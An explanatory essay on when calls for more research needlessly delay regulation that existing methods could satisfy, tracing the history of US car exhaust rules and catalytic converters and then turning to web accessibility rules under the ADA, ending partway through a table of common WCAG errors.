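# When calls for more research delay regulation that existing technology could already satisfy

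## What does it mean to say that a rule must wait for research?

Regulation often requires firms to do something they do not yet do, such as build engines that emit less carbon monoxide or websites that blind people can use. One standard reply from firms is that nobody can comply until researchers solve an open problem, so the government should pay for the research, or wait for it, and regulate afterwards. Independent engineers and scientists sometimes say the same. Sometimes this is correct, as it would be if a law required hospitals to cure every cancer by next spring. In other cases, a simpler method that would have satisfied the rule already existed, but the debate was about a more ambitious one.

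Disputes of this kind have arisen over website accessibility, video captions, American limits on car exhaust, the blocking of known illegal images on online platforms, explanations for automated refusals (of a loan, for instance), and the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Some people who say that a rule must wait are stalling, some are honestly mistaken, and some are right.

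### Doubt about the harm and doubt about the remedy

Someone who asks for more research before regulation may doubt that there is a harm worth regulating, or may accept the harm but doubt that anyone knows how to prevent it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects recent examples of doubt about harm. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote a letter opposing a California AI bill because, they said, there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The paper compares that letter to a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action, and argues that too high a standard of evidence can itself prevent governments from gathering evidence. The comparison may be unfair to the letter, but the dispute is still about whether a danger is real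 and how large it is, and no invention would settle that.

People can also doubt the remedy. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and Levi, 2020) describes arguments that accept climate change but still justify doing little, partly by casting doubt on whether anyone can reduce emissions enough. In Carbon Brief's *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action*, one of the paper's authors objects that such arguments distract from policies that governments could adopt quickly and that have worked in many countries, such as building retrofits. The same author grants that debate about technological options is reasonable and necessary, and that it is often unclear whether a speaker wants delay at all. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) likewise acknowledges that an interest group and a worried citizen can use the same argument.

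Whether smog injures people is a separate question from whether a carmaker can build a cleaner engine. Only doubt about the remedy, in this case the engine, can support the claim that a rule must wait for a method, so the exhaust, caption and image disputes are disputes about the remedy.

### The parts of a feasibility claim

A feasibility claim is a statement that regulated parties can or cannot meet a rule with given technology, by a given date, at a given cost. Without those details, it is hard to tell what would make the claim true. "Carmakers cannot meet this limit" might mean that no engineer knows how to meet it, that the known method is too expensive, or that the factories need three more years.

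Under the American Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a vehicle emission standard takes effect after the period that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finds necessary for "the development and application of the requisite technology". In deciding that period, the EPA head considers the cost of compliance within it. In one of its vehicle rules, the EPA breaks this provision down into technological feasibility, cost and lead time.

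A rule is technically feasible if some known method can achieve what it requires. American workplace law has an unusually detailed version of this test because Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces how the courts and the agency interpreted those words. The Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". Lower courts added that the technology must either be in use already or be far enough along that firms could refine and distribute it before the deadline. OSHA treats an exposure limit as technologically feasible if ventilation, enclosures and careful working habits can achieve it "in most operations most of the time", a loose standard that does not require success in every operation all of the time.

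A rule is economically feasible if the regulated parties can bear the cost of the method. OSHA presumes they can if compliance costs an industry less than 1% of its revenues and less than 10% of its profits, and it looks more closely at industries above either threshold. Courts have accepted standards that would ruin some marginal firms, as long as the industry and its competitive structure survive. So even if a factory owner is right that a rule will close the factory, that doesn't by itself make the rule economically infeasible in the legal sense.

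Lead time is the period between the adoption of a rule and the date by which firms must meet it. For heavy vehicles, the Clean Air Act requires a new standard to begin no earlier than the model year that starts four years after its adoption, and to stay in place for at least three model years. People argue about lead time separately from technology, and regulators as well as firms argue that more time is needed. In the California Attorney General's *Multi State Comment on Revision of Tier 4 Standards*, a group of states disputes the EPA's claim that carmakers need more time to meet a set of emission limits.

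These questions are worth keeping apart because they have different answers. If no method exists, somebody has to do research. If a method exists but costs too much, the government can subsidise it, exempt small firms, or decide that the benefit is not worth the money. If the factories are too slow, it can move the date. In public argument, an objection often shifts from one question to another. A trade association says that meeting the rule is impossible, and a critic names a firm that already does it. The association then replies that the firm's method is too expensive and, once somebody produces a price, that the deadline is too close. Either of these later objections may be right, but the critic's example had already removed the basis for requesting research.

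To call a rule technically infeasible is to claim that no known method can satisfy it, so a single working method refutes the claim. Much expert testimony about unsolved problems shows only that the most advanced method is not ready, which doesn't rule out the others.

### Performance standards and technology-forcing standards

How much this matters depends on how the regulator writes the rule. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the means to the regulated party, while a design standard prescribes the means. Performance standards can be vague or precise. In the paper's example, a rule about vegetation beside a railway might require that it not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone with a tape measure can check the three feet.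 The vaguer wording leaves room for years of argument over what counts as compliance, and so over whether compliance is possible.

Some regulators therefore attach a test to the required result. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, reports the historian Lee Vinsel's observation that American car rules set both a criterion and a testing protocol, which left engineers free to design whatever would pass. Coglianese (2017) warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based rules can work badly where officials cannot define, measure or monitor the result. The EU's AI Act is a current example of performance-based regulation. The European Commission describes the Act's requirements as "result-oriented" and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice.

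A technology-forcing standard is a performance standard that a regulator deliberately sets beyond what products on sale can do. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses a stronger definition, under which existing technology cannot meet the standard at all. Many of the disputes involve technology that falls between these definitions, because a device can work in a laboratory, or in another industry, for years before anyone builds it into a product. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) distinguishes cases where regulation need only spread a technology already known to work, which it calls diffusion, from cases where the technology is missing and regulation has to stimulate research and development. It also notes that people may call a rule stringent because it demands a large cut in exposure, because compliance using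 existing technology is costly, or because compliance requires a significant technological change, so a demand for a large cut is not by itself evidence that the science is missing.

The Supreme Court considered technology forcing in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), in which a St. Louis electricity company argued that it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for a unanimous court that Congress had meant to make polluters develop devices that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible". The EPA therefore had no power to reject a state's plan because its limits seemed infeasible. The company could still raise its difficulties with the state agency that wrote the plan, or ask for a variance, which is temporary permission to exceed the limit. It had already obtained some variances.

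A useful objection to a technology-forcing standard would be that nobody can develop a compliant product by the deadline. The lack of a compliant product on sale is not an objection, because the regulator knew about it when setting the standard.

### What makes a delay needless

To show that a call for research delayed a rule needlessly, one has to establish four things:

1. what the rule required, with its exceptions and its deadline;
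2. what research the objectors said was missing;
3. which method already existed when they objected;
4. what evidence shows that this method would have met the rule as written.

A method that meets the last two conditions is a sufficient existing method. The date matters because almost any objection looks foolish when judged against a device invented ten years later.

Evidence that the method would have worked is usually the hardest to find. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Rule Making in Action* explains why for pollution control: equipment that works well in one climate or with one raw material may not work at all in another climate or with another material, and what suits a large modern plant may be wrong for a small old one. A successful demonstration counts only if its conditions resemble those the rule covers. If the rule allows exceptions, failure at one plant does not rule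 the method out.

It can also be unclear whether a method counts. In 2006 OSHA set a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre for hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that welders and platers breathe in. The agency had proposed 1 microgram, but found that ventilation and working practices could not achieve that in a substantial number of industries. Respirators could have closed the gap, but *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* shows that the agency leaves them out of its analysis of technological feasibility, even though it orders workers to wear them where ventilation falls short. OSHA explained its reluctance in an earlier rule on cadmium, saying that respirators are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk and work. Still, it estimated that the 5-microgram limit left between 10 and 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over 45 years of exposure. Whether a sufficient method existed depends on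 whether respirators count, which research into ventilation cannot settle.

### Answering a harder rule than the one proposed

The most common error in these disputes is to show that nobody can meet a requirement stricter than the one in the rule. The rule may require a result, while the objector assumes it must be produced without human labour. It may allow some mistakes, while the objector assumes perfect accuracy, or cover ordinary cases, while the objector asks about every conceivable case. Congress foresaw a similar problem when it drafted the workplace safety law. *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), a decision of OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations, quotes the Supreme Court's account that legislators feared people might read the law as demanding absolute safety, "an impossible standard", and so insisted on feasible goals.

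An invented example illustrates the error. A town council passes an ordinance requiring every rented home to have, within eighteen months, an alarm on each floor that sounds when smoke reaches a stated density. Each model of alarm must pass a bench test at that density. The manufacturers' association writes to the council, arguing that people die in fires because they learn of the fire too late, and that the real answer is a sensor that predicts a fire from overheating wires and changes in the air before anything burns. No such sensor is reliable yet, so the association asks for a five-year research programme and for the ordinance to be delayed until the findings are reported.

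Every factual statement in the letter may be true, but the ordinance requires smoke detection, and the missing research is about predicting fire. Shops in the town already sell smoke alarms. If those alarms pass the bench test, they are enough to meet the ordinance without the predictive sensor, even if the sensor might one day save many lives.

Suppose the association writes again and points out that smoke alarms go off when somebody burns toast. This is a false positive, a case that a detection system flags wrongly, and it matters because annoyed tenants take out the batteries. If the ordinance sets no limit on false alarms, the complaint is a reason to criticize or improve the ordinance, but manufacturers can still comply. If the ordinance allows at most one false alarm per home per year, the bench test is no longer enough evidence, because it measures only the response to smoke. Somebody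 would also have to put alarms in kitchens and count the false alarms.

Or suppose the association reports that its members can make 3,000 alarms in eighteen months and the town needs 8,000. This is a claim about lead time, which the council can check against order books. If it is true, the council can start with the oldest buildings. A landlord who cannot afford the alarms raises a question of economic feasibility. A deaf tenant will not hear the alarm, which is a serious gap in protection and a good reason to add a flashing light, but it does not show that landlords cannot install what the ordinance describes.

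Suppose the council instead requires a device that warns residents *before* a fire starts. The association sends the same first letter, word for word, and this time it is right, because nothing in the shops would meet the rule. A council member who offered a smoke alarm as proof otherwise would be making the manufacturers' earlier mistake in reverse, by offering a method that meets an easier rule than the one proposed. Since the same letter can be wrong about one rule and right about another, reading the objection alone isn't enough to tell whether it is sound.

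### Research while a rule is in force

None of this is an argument against research. The predictive sensor may be worth the full cost of its five-year programme, and existing methods are often expensive or clumsy enough that a better one would be worth having. The question is whether the rule has to wait for that research.

Wansley argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that agencies put off rules on new technologies because they lack information about the risk or how to reduce it, and that the industry meanwhile grows strong enough to block the rule that the information would have justified. He proposes that agencies run experiments and impose limits while the experiments last. He would not use this approach everywhere, because he sees little to gain from further experiments where the science is already settled, and because some harms take decades to appear.

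Congress had combined regulation and research in another way in the Clean Air Act. The section that sets numerical limits for car exhaust also directs the EPA to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to study whether carmakers could technically meet them, and requires a progress report every six months from July 1971.

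## Did carmakers need new science to clean up exhaust?

For much of the 1960s and 1970s, American carmakers told regulators that they could not clean up exhaust by the deadlines. They said this about three demands, and it was truer of some than of others. California required moderate cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide on 1966 models, and the carmakers already had equipment that could achieve them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in the same two pollutants by 1975. A suitable device was running on test cars by then, but nobody had made it by the million. The Act also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976, and the carmakers had no method for achieving that.

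Nitrogen oxides were much harder to control because of how they form. Hydrocarbons in exhaust are mostly unburned fuel, and carbon monoxide comes from fuel that burned with too little oxygen, so more air and more complete combustion reduce both. Nitrogen oxides form when the engine's heat makes the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine, so hot, efficient combustion tends to produce more of them.

### California's limits for 1966 cars

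Cleaning exhaust with a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, was already a familiar idea in 1964. Eugene Houdry, a French-born oil-refining engineer, had patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s, and firms sold converters for mining equipment and other machinery. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of catalytic converters written for the U.S. Department of Transportation, recounts that in 1957 the carmakers' joint research group called catalysts the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust. The group also warned readers not to expect them on cars soon. Converters were noisy, hot and bulky, they worked badly until they warmed up, and the lead in petrol ruined them.

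In 1963 California passed a law requiring exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical systems were available at a reasonable cost. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) gives the limits as 4.3 grams of hydrocarbons and 44 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about half of what a car without controls emitted. The equipment had to last 12,000 miles.

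In March 1964 the carmakers told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices from independent suppliers. Three were catalytic converters, from American Cyanamid with Walker, W. R. Grace with Norris-Thermador, and Universal Oil Products with Arvin. The fourth was an afterburner from American Machine and Foundry with Chromalloy. In August the carmakers announced they would meet the limits on 1966 models after all, using their own equipment.

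That equipment contained no catalyst. Chrysler adjusted the carburettor to mix more air with each unit of fuel and delayed the spark, so that less unburned fuel left the engine. General Motors (GM), Ford and American Motors made similar adjustments and added a pump that blew air into the hot gases as they left the cylinders. The extra oxygen let leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide keep burning in the exhaust. According to Dexter, Chrysler's system cost less than the suppliers' devices, and the other carmakers' systems cost about as much as those devices.

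The carmakers already had most of this when they named the later date. The evidence is in a confidential Justice Department memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). GM engineers had described their air-injection system in a technical paper in 1962. Early in 1964, Chrysler began delivering about a thousand cars with its system to Los Angeles County, whose hydrocarbon limit was only slightly looser than the state's. An internal Ford document said the company was preparing to meet the requirement on 1966 models and recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture".

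A sufficient method already existed, although it was not the one California had certified. The chairman of the state's pollution board testified that the carmakers' systems worked better than the certified catalysts. He said the board had been dissatisfied with the catalysts and had approved them to force the industry to fit its own equipment. Some models probably did need the extra year in the carmakers' timetable. A GM research manager pointed out that the companies met the earlier date only because the board exempted many combinations of engine and transmission for 1966.

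An article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009) reports that carmakers used none of the suppliers' four certified devices, and that many independent developers left the field, saying California's process was too unreliable to justify investment.

### The antitrust case of 1969

On 10 January 1969 the federal government sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to the memorandum by the government's lawyers, the evidence showed that the companies had agreed in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls without royalties, which meant that no company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. The lawyers thought it also showed that the companies had agreed to announce new controls together and install them on the same date.

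One of the lawyers' examples is the crankcase valve, a simpler device than any exhaust control. Some gas leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, and on older cars it then escaped into the air. The valve sends it back into the engine to burn. Vehicles had used such valves since before the Second World War to keep mud out of the crankcase, and the companies fitted them to 1961 cars in California. The chief engineer of Chevrolet wrote that every GM division could supply them nationwide for 1962 if the law required it. The companies waited until 1963 to fit them nationwide, after a senator had threatened legislation.

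No court tested these allegations, because the parties settled on 29 October 1969. The judgment states that it is neither a finding nor an admission. According to the memorandum itself, the evidence did not show a boycott of the independent suppliers, partly because the carmakers' own systems compared well on performance and cost. The memorandum is strong evidence of what particular engineers wrote to each other, but weaker evidence of a conspiracy.

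The settlement barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls or exchanging confidential research on them, and required them to license existing patents to anyone free of charge. For ten years they could not file a joint statement about whether they could meet a standard, or meet it by a given date, unless the regulator authorised it, so each company would usually have to make its own claim about feasibility. But Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* says the ban on sharing research left an "information vacuum" just as the EPA needed to find out what the industry could do.

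### Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide after 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 was far more demanding than California's earlier rule. It required cars to stay within its emission limits for 50,000 miles. In 1973, the EPA replaced the 1975 limits with looser interim ones.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| California, 1966 models | 4.3 | 44 | no limit |
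| Original federal limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Original federal limits for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Johnson writes that no technology existed to meet these standards when Congress passed the Act. That is true if "technology" means a system ready to install on a car and last 50,000 miles, but the basic chemistry was much older. Some engineers thought regulation was the way to get it into cars. In 1970, Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued that the government had to shape the market because buyers would not choose to pay extra for cleaner cars, as Johnson notes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*.

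Most carmakers chose the oxidation catalyst, a metal can in the exhaust pipe that holds a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of ceramic pellets, thinly coated with platinum or a similar metal. Hot exhaust and some extra air pass over the coating, where carbon monoxide combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide (2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂), and hydrocarbons turn into carbon dioxide and water. Without the catalyst, these reactions would need a much hotter flame. The EPA estimated that even a mediocre catalyst would destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons passing through it.

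Catalysts needed unleaded petrol because lead from the fuel coats the metal and keeps the exhaust gases from touching it. Refiners added lead to raise the octane rating, which stops fuel from igniting too early. The carmakers' 1957 research group had thought it more practical to invent a catalyst that could withstand lead than to remove lead from the exhaust. Taking the lead out of the petrol turned out to be easier. In January 1973 the EPA issued rules to make fuel with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon available across the country in time for the 1975 models. Chrysler estimated that refining it would cost 4 cents a gallon. A study that the EPA found better documented estimated less than a quarter of a cent.

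#### What the companies said

The Act let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was not available. Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, GM and the truck maker International Harvester applied for suspensions in 1972, and at the hearings that spring the carmakers said the technology was not ready for mass production. Engelhard, a catalyst manufacturer, said its converter had met the limits on the road for 25,000 miles, and later that year it announced a successful run of the full 50,000.

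Ford objected that Engelhard had used specially purified petrol and oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975, and had not followed the official driving cycle. The criticism was fair, since a catalyst that survives on unusually clean fuel may fail on ordinary fuel. But according to Dexter, Ford had already contracted with Engelhard for up to 60% of the converters it would need in the 1975 to 1977 model years, so it was less doubtful than it sounded.

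The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspension in May 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back to him in February 1973, holding that a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken delay. By the new hearings that March, the American companies no longer agreed with one another. All still denied that catalysts could meet the 1975 limits nationwide. But GM and Ford thought they could put catalysts on every car they sold in California in 1975, while Chrysler opposed using them on any 1975 model.

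Chrysler's record made its objections harder to trust. Ruckelshaus found that the company had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. He added that American Motors, which was also small, had spent about as much as Chrysler in proportion to its market share. Engelhard accused Chrysler of dropping it as a supplier for publicly contradicting the company. Chrysler denied this, saying its reasons were economic.

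#### Durability, fuel and mass production

Chen and colleagues note that the industry's public campaign relied more on arguments about cost than on claims of technical impossibility. At the hearings, the companies also made technical arguments, some of which were good.

Durability was a serious objection in 1972, when no carmaker had yet kept a car within the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. A year later, six cars from GM's latest test fleet had covered the distance. Three met the limits at the end and two more nearly did. Chrysler reported that as many as 40% of its catalysts had failed in testing, but the EPA found that carmakers often counted any physical damage as a failure. One badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide. Chrysler had also designed its tests to overstress parts, and they had broken about ten times as often as in normal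 driving.

EPA staff then estimated how many 1975 cars would pass the official test. They adjusted the companies' results for outdated parts and unsuitable fuel, simulated the test many times, and kept only predictions in which they had 95% confidence. By this cautious estimate, GM could certify at least 93% of its sales, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26%, and Chrysler none. The industry total was 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought was too little to meet the demand for cars.

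The fuel objection was weak even then. GM expected no loss of fuel economy compared with its current cars, American Motors expected essentially none, and Chrysler estimated a 3% loss, which it called negligible. Catalysts ended up saving fuel. Earlier controls had cut emissions by making the engine run less efficiently, but with a catalyst cleaning the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for mileage again.

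The carmakers' best argument was that mass production would be difficult. Fitting every 1975 car would take more than ten million catalysts, and neither the car industry nor its suppliers had made anything like them in bulk. GM had ordered machinery before finishing the design, and warned that "serious unforeseen production problems are very probable". Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers. But Walker, which made catalyst containers and stood to lose money from a delay, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and W. R. Grace gave a milder one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences judged that the industry could make enough cars to meet demand, but most of the panel still thought a year's suspension prudent.

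#### Honda's engine

Honda showed that a car could meet the 1975 limits without a catalyst. Its CVCC engine (for "compound vortex controlled combustion") has a small extra chamber beside the main one in each cylinder. The small chamber receives a fuel-rich mixture, which a spark lights easily. The flame then spreads into the main chamber and ignites a much leaner mixture that a spark plug alone would not light reliably. Because the main chamber has plenty of air, the fuel burns almost completely and leaves little carbon monoxide or hydrocarbon.

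All the Honda cars the EPA tested met the 1975 limits "with ease", according to Ruckelshaus's decision. Honda reported the same of a Chevrolet Vega it had converted, and had begun adapting full-sized Chevrolets. These results showed that a known engine could meet the limits, but not that American carmakers could build ten million such engines by 1975. Ruckelshaus thought they would need well over five years to change their production equipment, and Honda itself did not expect any American cars to use its system by 1975.

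#### Catalysts reach the road

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits for a year. He found that mass production was feasible, but the decisive consideration, he said, was the risk that putting catalysts on every car at once would shut down assembly lines. But he set interim limits for California strict enough to require catalysts on all passenger cars sold there, about a tenth of the national market, so that each company would have to learn to make them. Most cars in other states could meet their looser limits without catalysts. Time magazine reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II promised to get the limits softened.

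Later that year Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. GM undermined their case by testifying that its catalysts were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their price of about $150. GM had commercial reasons to want the catalysts on the road. One observer later estimated that it had invested about $215 million in them, and its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's.

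Most new cars in the 1975 model year had catalysts. According to Dexter, GM fitted them to all its cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. An article from *Science*, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975), puts GM's share at 85%. GM had called a nationwide introduction that year too risky, but by either figure it carried one out. The danger it described may have been real in early 1973, but it did not prevent a much larger launch than the EPA had required.

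These cars met the interim limits, which were more than three times as high as the original ones. According to the article in *Science*, the cars had achieved 83% of the final goal, and EPA research and National Academy of Sciences studies left little doubt that the rest was technically feasible. The EPA nevertheless gave carmakers another year in 1975 because of worries that catalysts would emit dangerous amounts of sulphuric acid. This danger never materialised. In 1977 Congress put off the original hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and the EPA waived the carbon monoxide limit for about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars.

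So the carmakers had a much stronger case for more time to meet the 1975 deadline than for waiting until somebody found a new method.

### Nitrogen oxides and the three-way catalyst

An oxidation catalyst does almost nothing about nitrogen oxides, because it adds oxygen and these gases must lose oxygen to break down. Carmakers controlled them by delaying the spark and by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders to lower the combustion temperature. Both methods made the engine less efficient, and the loss in efficiency grew as the limits tightened. Neither Honda's engine nor an electronically controlled "lean burn" engine that Chrysler was developing could meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without extra equipment.

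Another option was to put two catalysts in a row. The first removed oxygen from the nitrogen oxides and the second dealt with the other two pollutants. The first worked properly only if the engine ran on a fuel-rich mixture, which wasted petrol.

A three-way catalyst does both jobs in one unit. It contains rhodium as well as platinum, and makes the pollutants react with one another. Carbon monoxide takes the oxygen from nitric oxide, for example, leaving nitrogen and carbon dioxide (2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂). But this works only in a narrow range, at about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. The catalyst stops removing nitrogen oxides efficiently if there is slightly more air, and lets hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide through if there is slightly less. An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture steady enough as a driver sped up and slowed down.

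The solution was to measure the exhaust and keep correcting the fuel mixture. A sensor in the exhaust pipe detects how much oxygen remains after combustion and sends a signal to a small computer. The computer adds fuel to the next mixture if there is too much oxygen and cuts it back if there is too little. These continual corrections keep the exhaust within the range where the catalyst can treat all three pollutants.

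Chemists had known for some years that rhodium could break down nitrogen oxides. Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but nobody had yet shown that a complete system would last on a car. Early in 1975, GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the device "a theoretical possibility", which was probably a fair description given what was available.

While the work went on, the EPA postponed the limit of 0.4 grams per mile from 1976 to 1977, and Congress then postponed it to 1978.

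On 2 June 1976 California's Air Resources Board announced test results for Volvos with a three-way catalyst from Engelhard and a sensor and fuel injection from the German firm Bosch. Four cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, adjusted for 50,000 miles of wear. They met all of Congress's original limits and emitted less than half the nitrogen oxides allowed. They also used less fuel than the more polluting Volvos on sale in other states.

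The results came out while Congress was debating whether to postpone the limits again, and carmakers were furious. Ford's head of car engineering called the board's statement "half a press release". Some of the technical criticism was reasonable. California's test procedure was easier than the EPA's, the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and fuel injection cost about $150 more than a carburettor. Volvo's engine had four cylinders, and nobody had yet shown that the system worked on the larger engines common in American cars. The catalyst used about one part rhodium to five parts platinum, but mines produced the metals at about one to nineteen, so fitting it to every car might have used up the rhodium supply.

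The board recommended keeping the nitrogen oxide limit at 2 grams for 1978 and lowering it to 0.4 grams only in 1981, so even the officials publicising Volvo's success thought the industry needed five more years.

Several of the difficulties soon eased. In the 1978 model year, GM and Ford fitted some four-cylinder cars for California with three-way systems that used electronically controlled carburettors instead of costly fuel injection. Six- and eight-cylinder cars with three-way systems were on sale by the 1980 model year. GM planned to use the system on all its American cars from 1981.

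Congress relaxed the limit anyway. The 1977 amendments to the Act set it at 1.0 gram per mile from 1981, two and a half times the original figure. Amendments in 1990 required a 60% cut by 1994, which returned the limit to 0.4 grams per mile, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) describe in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. This was eighteen years after the original deadline.

The carmakers were right to say in the early 1970s that they had no adequate way to control nitrogen oxides in most cars. The missing work was largely engineering, in particular a durable sensor and cheap electronic control, but the finished system was not available in 1973. By mid-1976 their objections had narrowed to larger engines, cost and the supply of rhodium.

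### Did the delays help or hurt?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that the original deadlines were a mistake or that the EPA should have refused every delay. A deadline had pushed GM to invest in catalysts on a large scale, but the 1973 warnings about production were credible enough that a cautious regulator could reasonably allow another year.

Gerard and Lave, whose work on these rules includes *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), argue that much depends on how a government carries out such a mandate. In 2007 they compared the emission limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate, which fell on the same companies at about the same time but had quite different results. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave had attributed the difference to credibility in earlier work. The highway safety agency could postpone its own airbag deadline, while the EPA needed an act of Congress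 for any long delay, so carmakers had more reason to believe that the emission limits would eventually bind them.

Lee and colleagues object that this explanation assumes the industry could have developed both technologies in time and treats the technologies as a "black box". Catalysts required carmakers to work closely with outside suppliers, and how well they did so may matter as much as the threat of enforcement.

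The objection is strongest for nitrogen oxides. A more credible threat in 1973 might have led to earlier work on the sensor, but it could not have produced one that year. Gerard and Lave's account fits the oxidation catalyst better. The 1973 suspension lasted only one year and still forced every company to build catalysts for California, so a firm that had invested in them did not lose its market. The suppliers who won California's certification in 1964 had no such protection and sold nothing, because the carmakers could meet the limits without them.

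Companies with less to lose by contradicting Detroit's carmakers also added pressure. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, and Dexter argues that Volvo and Saab adopted the three-way system because rising costs in Sweden were hurting their American sales and they hoped to compete on technology. He thinks that without foreign carmakers, nobody might have shown that the system was practical for mass production, and Congress might have settled for much weaker limits.

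## Must accessible websites and captions wait for automation?

In April 2026 the US Department of Justice gave state and local governments another year to make their websites and mobile apps usable by disabled people. One of its reasons was that artificial intelligence could not yet reliably repair inaccessible pages in bulk. But the rule does not require AI, and web editors and programmers already do this work by hand. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a rule should wait for a cheaper method when a slower one works.

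### The web rule before 2026

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids state and local governments from excluding disabled people from their services. The Department of Justice has held since 1996 that this ban covers online communication, according to *NFB v. DOJ* (2026), the National Federation of the Blind's complaint in its lawsuit against the delay. But for almost three decades, no ADA regulation defined what makes a government website accessible.

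In 2010 the US Department of Justice announced that it was considering a web accessibility rule, and suggested deadlines of six months to two years. About 400 people and organisations commented. The Department asked for comments again in 2016, when one commenter wanted governments to comply immediately and the city of Portland wanted ten years. In December 2017 it withdrew both notices because it was reconsidering whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate". Since it was questioning the need for a rule, the delay after 2017 can't be blamed on missing technology.

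The Department proposed a rule in 2023 and adopted it on 24 April 2024. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had two years to comply. Smaller governments and special districts, which are separate public bodies such as water authorities, had three. The Department chose these dates partly because it had observed that more technology was available for making websites accessible than in 2010.

### What the standard requires

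The rule adopted version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), at Level AA. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the web's technical standards, published this version in 2018. Level AA contains 50 requirements, most of them performance standards.

Many of the requirements exist because blind people use screen readers, programs that speak the contents of a page or send them to a braille display. A screen reader cannot convey a photograph unless the page contains a written description of it. An editor types that description, called alternative text, into a field attached to the image. Someone filling in a form also needs to know which box is for a surname and which for a date of birth, so a programmer labels each box in the page's code.

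The contrast requirement helps people with poor sight. WCAG measures the contrast between text and background as

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5, and large text needs 3. Black on white scores 21. One common mid-grey on white scores 4.48 and fails, while the next darker shade scores 4.54 and passes. A designer can often correct this across a whole site by changing one colour setting.

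Keyboard access can take more work. People who cannot use a mouse need to reach every link, menu and button with keys. Standard web buttons already allow this, but a programmer who has built an unusual menu may have to rebuild it. Testing keyboard access requires little equipment, since somebody only has to try completing a task without the mouse.

Every year, the organisation WebAIM automatically checks the home pages of a million leading websites. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the 2026 check detected failures on 95.9% of them. Six kinds of error made up 96% of the errors detected, and they have been the same six since the survey began in 2019. WebAIM (2025) gives the frequency of each a year earlier.

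| Error | Home pages affected, 2025 | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 79.1% | Change the colour |
| Image without alternative text | 55.5% | Type a description |
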